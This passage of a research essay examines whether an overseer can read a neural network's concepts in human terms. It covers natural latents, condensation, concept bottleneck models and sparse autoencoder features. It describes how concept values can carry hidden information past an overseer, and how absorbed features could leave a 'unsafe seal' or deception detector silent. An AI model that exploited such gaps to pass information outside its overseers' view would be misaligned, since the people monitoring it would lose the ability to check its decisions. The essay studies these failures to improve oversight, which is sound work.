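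One partial repair from Wentworth and Lorell is to build the latent variable by redrawing each observation at random, given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' variables still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. The general bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, and Wentworth and Lorell call it mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives another partial repair for agents that combine their forecasts into a weighted average. If a variable is approximately natural under the average and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural under each forecast.

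A reader of the 2025 paper argued that a stronger theorem would have a further implication. If a superintelligence were only slightly better than people at modelling some part of the world, its concepts for that part would have to map approximately to theirs. The authors replied that this is correct if the theorem holds under approximate agreement, but that the theorem doesn't always hold in that case.

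### Dividing up the observations

Temperature is redundant only if the chunks of gas are big enough. The velocities of three molecules give an estimate with a typical error of nearly half the true value, so a model that treats the gas as clusters of three can't estimate the temperature accurately from any one cluster.

The same is true of a die with an unknown bias. A single roll reveals little about the bias, but the two halves of a series of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent over the two halves, though not over single rolls.

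The theorem takes the division into parts as given, so people and a machine could know all the same facts and still not meet its conditions. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant over patches of a photograph if every patch includes some of the frame, but not if the machine's patches are so small that some show only a tyre.

### Terms that no single observation reveals

Many words that matter most for safety, such as "consent", don't seem to be natural latents. Suppose the two observations are a patient's signed form and a recording of an interview. Redundancy requires that each alone be enough to determine whether the patient consented. But a patient who signs under threat leaves the same signature as a willing one, and with enough rehearsal may give the same interview.

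An AI's concepts may still determine consent. The guarantee has to hold for any variables Bob might use, even the worst, and a particular AI may use better ones. If it models both the threat and the signature, its model may contain everything needed to tell coercion from consent. But the theorem can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from studying the AI.

People could also include more observations, such as what the patient says years later or does once the threat has gone. These might reveal whether the consent was real, but someone determined to hide the coercion would try to corrupt them too.

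Even for a concept that passes every test, the theorem proves only that a function exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. In the LessWrong discussion, someone replying from their side warned that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models is probably deeply confused about natural abstractions and language.

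### Concepts that answer many questions

A single natural latent captures what every observation has in common, but human concepts come in layers, and some apply to only part of what we see. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many concepts at once.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. A clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of those questions, and the goal is to keep the total amount of text small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to keep the equations in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. If they were copied into each subject's notebook, the clerk would fetch them twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

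Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works through a small case. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The data contain 4 bits: one for the topic and one for each word. The topic can go in different places:

| Where the topic is | Bits the clerk reads for words 1 and 2 | Bits those words contain |
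|---|---|---|
| With each word separately | 4 | 3 |
| In one notebook for all three words | 3 | 3 |
| In one notebook for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 4 | 3 |

The second arrangement is a perfect condensation, because answering any set of questions takes exactly as many bits as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data correspond. If we take a concept together with all the broader concepts above it, each agent's version determines the other's.

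*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result, with a single shared concept at the top. It also reports that one condition for a perfect condensation is that any single observation to which a concept contributes must be enough to determine that concept. In Kirchner's example, "cat" alone reveals that the topic is animals. This condition is a form of redundancy, so "consent" is as much of a problem for condensation as for natural latents.

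Condensation also requires both agents to organise the same data. In the gas, the temperature would go in a shared notebook and the remaining details of each chunk in its own notebook. If an AI can answer questions about individual molecules and a person has no such questions, they are organising different data, and the theorem doesn't connect the AI's extra detail to anything in the person's model.

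Perfect condensations are rare, and Demski notes that some data don't allow even an approximate one. He also says that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed and that its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. According to *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), the concepts in two nearly perfect condensations should match one to one if the concepts within each are sufficiently distinct. Otherwise, a small set of concepts in one should determine each concept in the other.

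The weaker result is more interesting for composed descriptions because it would mean that someone could work out one agent's term from a few of the other's, though the rule for combining them might be too complicated to put into words. Eisenstat wants better examples of where such results apply. He suspects that many natural cases won't qualify, including the colours at different points of a visual scene, where the concepts for a tree and for one of its branches may be too close in scale to separate.

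Eisenstat's theory, like the theorem on natural latents, describes a good set of concepts but gives no procedure for finding one. Kirchner used the theory's scoring rule to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, dividing the text by word position. On random passages from the web, no method found concepts that saved a meaningful amount of reading. Kirchner attributes this to the division and suggests that dividing the text into phrases and clauses might work better. He did not test the central claim, that two good condensations of the same data agree, but he proposes doing so by training two concept-extracting networks from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts.

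## Classifiers that must predict through human concepts

Proofs about natural latents and condensations show when human terms could express what a machine represents. Researchers can also test whether human terms are enough by making a neural network predict from them and measuring how much accuracy it loses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisited an older two-stage design. The first stage takes an image and gives a value to each concept on a fixed list of human concepts, and the second predicts the answer from those values alone.

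### Grading knees and naming birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was identifying which of 200 species appeared in each of 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no traits such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the stages in three ways and compared the results with those of an ordinary network that ignored the concepts.

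| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Both stages together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| First stage, then the second on its output | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Each stage separately, the second on true values | 0.435 | 24.0% |

(The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.)

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee task. But this was the easier test of human vocabulary, because radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade. Nobody defines a bird species by a list of 112 traits, and on the bird task the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods.

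Some of that loss may come from misread traits rather than missing words. When Koh and colleagues trained the stages separately, the first stage got 3.4% of the trait values wrong, or about four traits per photograph. The knee data separate the two causes more clearly. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave the second stage the true values of all ten signs, and its error was 0.16, compared with 0.44 when it used the first stage's values. So the ten terms were nearly sufficient, and most of the error came from the first stage's mistakes in predicting their values.

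### Correcting the list

A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can change that value and let the second stage predict again. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with true ones. Correcting two of the ten signs cut the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird classifier's accuracy did not rise much until they had corrected several groups of traits, such as all the wing colours at once.

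No radiologists or birdwatchers took part, so these experiments don't show how well people would do. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never misidentify a trait and that all birds of a species look alike.

Corrections helped most when the stages had been trained separately. In one jointly trained knee network, Koh and colleagues weighted the concepts far less than the grade. Replacing the network's predicted concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, which suggests that the second stage was using more in those values than what their labels meant.

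### How a value carries more than its label

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The true value of "red wing" is 1 for both, so a second stage that receives only the true value can't distinguish them and is right half the time.

The first stage, however, produces decimals, which might be 0.73 for one species and 0.91 for the other. Both round to 1, or "red wing", but the second stage can learn that a value below 0.8 means the first species. This is called leakage. A value labelled with a human concept carries information that is not part of the concept's meaning.

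Joint training rewards this code. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty for giving a true trait a value of p is −ln p, which is 0.09 when p is 0.91 and 0.31 when p is 0.73. Using the lower value for half the birds therefore adds about 0.11 to the average penalty. Koh and colleagues gave each trait's penalty a weight of 0.01 in their bird network, which reduces that increase to 0.0011. Guessing between the two species carries a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, and the code removes nearly all of it.

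A single value written to three decimal places has about 500 possible settings above 0.5. That is enough to give each of the 200 species its own number, while a reader who rounds the value sees only "red wing" for every one of them.

Leakage also explains how correcting a concept to its true value can harm the prediction. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a network that gives "fur" a slightly higher value than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs. Setting "fur" to exactly 1 is accurate for either animal, but it erases the information the network uses to distinguish them.

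### Experiments that exposed leakage

One way to detect leakage is to shorten the list of concepts until it can't support an accurate prediction. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee networks with one clinical sign instead of ten. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single sign gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the sign. Jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, although their second stage also received just one number. For one sign, the true value gave an error of 0.80, while the network's value gave 0.44. Adding the other nine signs lowered that network's error only to 0.42.

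Leakage can occur without joint training, even though networks trained in separate stages did about as well as the true value of the sign would allow. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the first stage on these concepts alone, froze it, and trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using the first stage's output. True values would have given 50% accuracy, but the second stage reached 69%.

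Training did not reward the first stage for encoding whether a digit was odd. Its value for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the learned boundary between 4s and other digits, so the value carries information about the image's general shape. For example, a 9 may well score higher than a 0 because it looks more like a 4. The second stage can use any such pattern that correlates with being odd.

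The amount that leaks also depends on engineering choices unrelated to the concepts. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the answer correctly 74.5% of the time. Values from a trained first stage did so 95.9% of the time, or 89.5% if the first stage squeezed its outputs between 0 and 1. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts matter to the task.

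The hidden content can be odd. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a network encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which improves its score for the correct answer, "male". Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this leak, so the paper proposes starting with the concepts least related to the answer and checking whether the network's values for them predict the answer better than the true values do.

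### Forcing a yes or a no

The obvious remedy is to round every value before passing it to the second stage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. Accuracy was still high with decimal values, but rounding them lowered it to about 50%, where it should have been.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. A value of 0.73 may mean that the wing is in shadow and its colour is hard to determine. The same paper suggests running the first stage several times with random parts of it switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the resulting predictions. This kept the uncertainty without bringing back the leak.

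Rounded values can still give the second stage more information than people expect. Mahinpei and colleagues made up meaningless yes-or-no terms by randomly splitting the space of possible images in two, then tested how well these terms separated odd digits from even ones among images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random terms | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from decimal values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
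| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

None of the terms means "odd", but together they narrow down where an image lies, which is often sufficient to tell whether the digit is odd. An overseer could check all 100 answers, find every one correct, and still not notice that the list conveyed this.

A network could also use false concept predictions as a code, for instance by reporting a crest on every bird of a crestless species. Havasi and colleagues prevent this by training the second stage only on the true yes-or-no value of each concept, so it never learns the code. This lowers accuracy, because the second stage is now limited by any gaps in the list of concepts. In addition, if the first stage predicts each concept independently, it may report combinations that can't occur, such as fur and scales on the same animal. Havasi and colleagues therefore let the first stage take its earlier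 predictions into account when it makes the next one.

### Whether the list is complete

A way to measure the gaps comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Their completeness score compares the best accuracy a network can recover from the concept values with its ordinary accuracy, after subtracting what random guessing would achieve:

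completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

Suppose the answer is "yes" when at least two of three independent facts hold, each with probability 1/2, and the list includes only two of them. Half the time, the two listed facts agree and settle the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third fact, and a classifier limited to the list can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Its best possible accuracy is 75%, so if the ordinary network is always right, completeness is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

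Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck on this problem, labelling only two of the facts, and its accuracy was above 90%. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. By that definition, the leakage here was more than 15 percentage points.

Leaving out one concept can make all the others useless for prediction. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the answer depends on whether an odd number of independent facts hold. A list that includes every fact has a completeness of 1, but if any one is missing, the rest predict no better than chance and completeness falls to 0.

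Havasi and colleagues use a related score, the fraction of the available information about the answer that is contained in the concepts. Both scores are averages, so like the entropy measure they can hide a rare danger. If a list of concepts led the port to the right decision for every container except the 0.5% with ice plugs, and guessing were right half the time, the list's completeness would still be 0.99.

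### Adding an unlabelled remainder

If the list is incomplete, designers can give the second stage extra unlabelled values, hoping these will carry what the named concepts miss. Mahinpei and colleagues added one such value to their three-fact network. It didn't reliably pick up the missing fact, and the labelled values still leaked it. Given one case where the missing fact held and one where it didn't, a labelled value ranked the two correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 75% before the addition and 50% if nothing had leaked.

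Koh and colleagues had warned of another drawback, that correcting the value for wing colour changes only part of what the second stage receives if information about wing colour also reaches that stage outside the list.

The version from Havasi and colleagues uses yes-or-no values for the remainder too, and can average over them to give a second prediction based on the named concepts alone. An overseer could compare the two predictions. Cases where they differ may deserve a closer look, because the unnamed remainder has changed the answer.

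For *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained networks on the bird photographs with only 22 of the traits. A network with separately trained stages identified 47.6% of the birds. One with a remainder of 500 unlabelled values beside the 22 traits identified 73.3% and predicted the traits about as accurately. He adds that methods that find concepts automatically still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks.

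His network also responded well to corrections. During training, he repeatedly replaced its trait values with the true ones and penalised the network for wrong answers. This encourages the second stage to take wing colour from the value labelled "wing colour" and to use the remainder for everything else. Correcting the traits of a similar network trained without this penalty hardly helped.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the remainder supplies what the concept list lacks and each concept's contribution stays in its own labelled value, where people can change it. He argues that when the list is incomplete, a network without leakage also explains its answers only partially and is much less accurate, so he sees no reason to prefer it.

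That is a good argument for a birdwatcher who wants to know why the bird belongs to its species, but an overseer often needs to know why the network gave its answer. If nothing leaks, the listed values determine that answer, so they fully explain why the network gave it, even if it is wrong, though they can't explain why the bird belongs to its species. With 500 unlabelled values, the overseer no longer has that full explanation of the network's answer.

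He also compared the second stage's largest weights, which set how strongly each value counts towards each species. On average, 4.3 of the top five matched those of the network without the remainder, about as many as two networks without the remainder share with each other. He takes this as a sign that both kinds of network use the concepts in much the same way. But the remainder can affect predictions through hundreds of small weights, and the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must have come from something other than the meaning of the 22 traits.

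Other researchers still want to stop concept values from carrying extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a value can predict its concept well while also carrying other information. They penalise each value for any information beyond what its concept requires.

A low leakage score can mean that a classifier barely uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the answer than the true concepts do, using one training run of each of four designs. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept values scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts explained almost nothing about the answer.

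### From bird traits to oversight

These experiments matter for oversight mainly because ordinary training produced the leaks without any deception, sometimes before the network had been trained on the task its outputs would later be used for. Suppose a port's monitoring system gives "sealed" a value of 0.99 for welds and 0.97 for ice plugs, and a second stage uses the difference to pick the cheaper containers. The overseer sees "sealed" in both cases, so the list of concepts appears to explain the decision fully.

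These classifiers also show that training a network to fill in a human list doesn't ensure that its values reflect what it has detected. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which parts of a photograph influenced the value for wing pattern, the maps covered the whole bird. They caution that such maps may be unreliable for these networks, but the labels may explain the result. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same traits, so a network that recognises the species can fill in the wing pattern without examining the wing.

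The labels can even describe parts of a bird that are hidden in the photograph. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a study in which people used six traits to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. While preparing it, the researchers had to leave out photographs in which the chest or sides were hidden, because the data still listed traits for those parts. A network that learns from such data may report a striped chest on a bird facing away from the camera. The report may well be true, but it reads like an observation even though it is an inference from the species.

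The tasks are much narrower than anything an overseer of a capable system would face. Each has one answer from a fixed set, and people could label every concept in the training data. The first stage learns to reproduce those labels, so if a perfect fake fools the labellers, that stage will learn to report a diamond. Most tests for leakage also compare the network's values with the true ones, which the owner of the SmartVault doesn't have. The owner could still round the values and see whether the system's decisions change. A change would show that the decisions depend on the decimals, but not whether the decimals reflect uncertainty about the listed concepts or a distinction missing from the list.

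## Finer features in sparse autoencoders and their human labels

A concept bottleneck makes a network predict from a list of human concepts. Researchers can instead start with a network that has already learned its own categories, extract those categories from its activations, and then look for words that fit. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

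Individual neurons are hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is that the network stores more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons. The directions overlap slightly, but this causes few errors when few features are active at once.

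### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation, and let the dictionary hold a direction dᵢ for each feature i. The autoencoder computes

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The first line uses learned weights eᵢ and aᵢ to work out how strongly each feature is active. The second adds up the directions in those amounts to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

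which is the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The penalty pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes.

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained such dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries ranged in size from 512 to 131,072 features. The researchers worked out what the features meant only after training, by reading the passages in which each feature was active and checking how it changed the network's predictions.

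### One base64 feature becomes three

Base64 is a way of writing computer data using letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Researchers call this feature splitting.

One of the three features responded mostly to letters in base64 and another mostly to digits. The network receives text in short chunks called tokens and predicts the next one. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so a digit on its own means that the next token won't be a digit. Distinguishing digits from letters is therefore useful for prediction.

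The remaining feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, though at first it seemed to follow no rule. Its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, was the clue. When Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated it most, they found stretches of readable text, which the top strings for the other two features lacked.

"Base64 that encodes ordinary text" describes the feature by combining existing words. People could always have drawn this distinction, but no one looked for it until a finer dictionary prompted them to. This is encouraging for an overseer who has to report in human terms, but researchers solved this puzzle, so it doesn't show how many other puzzling features can't be described this way.

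### When features split, merge and recombine

Bricken and colleagues found that features can both split and merge between one dictionary and the next, so a larger dictionary may not draw every distinction that a smaller one draws. If features only split, they would form a tree, with each general feature branching into specific ones.

Merging alone doesn't break refinement. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to illustrate merging. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the larger set because each picture then needs only one active feature. But both dictionaries sort the pictures into the same nine groups, so each refines the other.

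To compare real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the rebuilding error fell, the feature carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the feature duplicated something already there, and they could swap it with its counterparts instead. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2, an early language model, and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close match in the smaller, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure".

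The swaps also reduced the error on average, so the larger dictionaries seem to keep most of what the smaller ones captured and add to it. This is roughly what refinement requires, but some distinctions may have become worse even though the average improved.

### A general feature with holes

A general feature can also fail to activate in specific cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead.

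The network still encodes the spelling of "short". The direction for "short" contains some of the "starts with S" direction. This component is only about a fifth as large as in the main S feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature sharply reduced the network's preference for the right letter, but made no significant difference after the researchers removed the feature's S component. They call this feature absorption.

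The sparsity penalty rewards it. Suppose a general feature with direction g is present in 25% of cases, and a specific feature with direction s is present in 5%, always together with the general one. When both are present, the activation is g + s, and the dictionary can rebuild it exactly in two ways:

| How the dictionary stores the specific feature | Total activity when both are present | Average activity over all cases |
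|---|---|---|
| As s alone, with the general feature also active | 2 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 |
| As g + s, with the general feature inactive | 1 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |

The error is zero either way, so training lowers the average activity by leaving a hole in the general feature. Many autoencoders require every direction to have length 1. The combined entry must then be active at √2 instead of 1, which makes the average about 0.27, still below 0.30. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the version with the hole.

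Absorption technically loses no information, since anyone who reads both features can tell that "short" starts with S. But the correct translation of "starts with S" is then "the S feature is active, or the 'short' feature is, or ...", and nobody supplies the rest of the list. Such a list does no harm when a feature for the letter L splits into one for capitals and one for lower case, because its two entries are obvious, but the exceptions in absorption seem arbitrary.

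Suppose the port's overseer monitors a feature labelled "unsafe seal". If the system encounters ice plugs often enough that the dictionary has a feature for them, that feature may absorb the general one. The overseer's alarm would then stay off for ice plugs but still work for rarer faults. Chanin and colleagues have a similar worry about using single features to detect deceptive behaviour.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place.

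A partial remedy is to train several dictionaries nested inside one another. The early features have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, so a specific feature can't stand in for a general one. In an artificial test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary autoencoder's general features failed to activate in some cases where they should have, while the nested one recovered the true features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nesting also substantially reduces absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but it doesn't guarantee that repeated training runs will find the same features.

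### Taking the Einstein feature apart

Features in a large dictionary can be combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features instead of on activations. This meta-dictionary has 2,304 entries and represents each feature with about four on average. It breaks a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

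This resembles a composed description, and it keeps much of the feature's meaning. When Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options, the model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

But four of the five options were random features, and it is easy to tell Einstein from something like a programming term. Most of the same list also fits Johann Encke, a German astronomer. Choosing among five equally likely options takes 2.3 bits of information, while picking one feature out of 49,152 takes 15.6. Across the whole dictionary, the parts account for only 55% of the variation in the features' directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever makes Einstein different from other famous German scientists.

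The parts are also only added together, so there is no obvious way to express relations between them. A sum of "scientist", "Germany" and "moving" would not distinguish "a scientist who left Germany" from "a scientist who moved to Germany". Some parts are not very useful as explanations. A feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and while a person could guess why the cities appear, they wouldn't put them in a definition.

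### Different runs find different features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that a dictionary of unlimited size would find it. Leask and colleagues doubt that making dictionaries larger leads to a single correct set, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights as well as its size and training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network and text, changing only the starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

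Kirchner had proposed a test of this kind for the theory of condensation. The ordinary sparse autoencoder does badly on it, though the theory predicts agreement only between good condensations.

The disagreement may matter less than the 30% suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. The features that reappeared accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the network's predictions. Those that didn't had little effect individually and were mostly rare features that responded to surface details of the text. Together, though, the unstable features reflected a reproducible part of the activations that each run divided up differently.

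A dictionary feature is partly a product of the method that found it. If two dictionaries for the same network group its activations differently, and neither is just a finer version of the other, then at least one doesn't match the network's own categories. A correct label for a feature in that dictionary would describe a category that came from the researchers' method.

### What the dictionary leaves unexplained

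A dictionary also misses part of each activation. To find out how much this matters, researchers replace the activation with the rebuilt version and measure how much worse the network predicts the next token. They compare that with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros, or with its average value. Leask and colleagues give these figures for one layer of GPT-2:

| Features in the dictionary | Rebuilding error | Damage compared with zeros | Damage compared with the average |
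|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Using 128 times as many features cuts the rebuilding error by 58%. The damage to predictions falls further, to 2% or 3%, but this is again an average, so a rare distinction could still be lost.

The error left when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation is partly predictable. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error, and more than 90% of its size. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Adding features may therefore be a slow way to capture the rest.

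### How researchers score a label

Dictionaries are too large for people to name every feature, so researchers have a language model write most of the labels. They give the model passages in which a feature is active, and it writes a short description. A reader, usually another language model, then gets only the description and some new text, and predicts where the feature will be active. The label's score is how closely the predictions match the real activity. In simpler versions, the reader determines only whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, or whether certain marked words fit the description.

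A label can do well on such a test while missing a distinction the feature makes. Suppose a feature is active only on plural nouns in scientific text, and its label is "plural nouns". A reader uses the label to judge whether the feature is active on each of 100 words, of which 50 are words on which it is active and 50 are random words on which it isn't. The reader correctly says "yes" to the first 50. If 1 in 25 of the random words is a plural noun, the reader wrongly says "yes" to 2 of them and scores 98%. If the 50 inactive words were all plural nouns from novels, the reader would say "yes" to every word and score 50%.

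Some recent tests therefore include harder cases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one language model to write the descriptions and another to test them. It adds passages in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a label as a hypothesis to be tested by whether it separates the intended property from the alternatives.

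Many features share a label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" was the label for 101 of the features. Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information. By the conditional entropy used earlier for "stuffy", a reader who knows the label still lacks 2.85 of those bits on average, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

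The figure overstates how much meaning the labels leave out. McCann pools features from two networks and many layers, and a feature in one layer may draw the same distinction as a feature in another. But duplication across layers can't explain every case, since all ten features labelled "she" come from a single layer.

The experts often knew more than they put in their labels. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features include remarks such as "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". In these cases at least, they had words for the finer distinction but left them out to keep the label short. McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of passages, one where the feature is active and one where a similar feature is active instead. A label that fits both passages would score no better than chance.

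### Labels that fail stricter tests

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gave an early warning about written labels. It tested GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. One test checked whether a neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description, and only on that text. Another changed the neuron's activity to see whether the network then behaved as though the concept had changed. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

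Those descriptions were for neurons, which sparse autoencoders were meant to improve on. In Anthropic's study, a human judge gave the median neuron 0 for interpretability, because the judge couldn't even guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12. But McCann cites later work in which labels scored about as well for dictionaries trained on random, untrained networks as for those trained on real ones. When Bricken and colleagues tried something similar earlier by shuffling their network's weights, they could make sense of the features that responded to a single token but few others. So a human judge may notice a difference that an automatic score misses.

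Scores can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a public collection of tests in which the reader sees passages with some words marked. In 91% of the passages where the feature was active, its peak fell on the middle word. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked got 98% right, compared with 84% for language models that were given the label. The collection didn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them, and a more cautious reconstruction lowered the rule's score to 88%. Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut, though few passages could have revealed it.

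Chen then cut passages from ordinary text at random points, which removed the clue. When a commercial model used the real labels, its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the activity of 49 features. With the labels shuffled, the correlation was 0.013. The labels clearly carry information, but the predictions made with them account for only about 11% of the variation in activity. Some of the shortfall may come from the model making the predictions, since a smaller open model given the same task reached a correlation of only 0.194.

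### Distinctions that only people draw

Poor labels and holes in features don't show that a network lacks a human concept. Strict refinement is easy to satisfy for whole activations. If every passage in a collection produces a different list of numbers, those numbers determine any classification of the passages, even one the network never uses. More informative tests are whether a simple formula can recover the human distinction from the numbers and whether the network relies on that distinction.

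"Starts with S" passes both tests, because a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off) correctly classifies "short", and the network uses the same direction when it spells the word. No single dictionary feature in the study by Chanin and colleagues matched the probes, so for this concept the network's activations support the human distinction better than the features that researchers extracted from them.

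Other human distinctions may be missing from the network. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that language models capture some fine distinctions of meaning less well than people do. If a model merges meanings that people separate, its concepts don't refine the human ones in those cases. A weak result could also mean that the model stores the distinction somewhere the researchers didn't look.

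A calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows why training might produce such a gap. Suppose a network has one neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct word. If the neuron is on only in A, the network predicts A's word with certainty but divides its probability evenly among three words in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours merging A with B, however different they seem to people.

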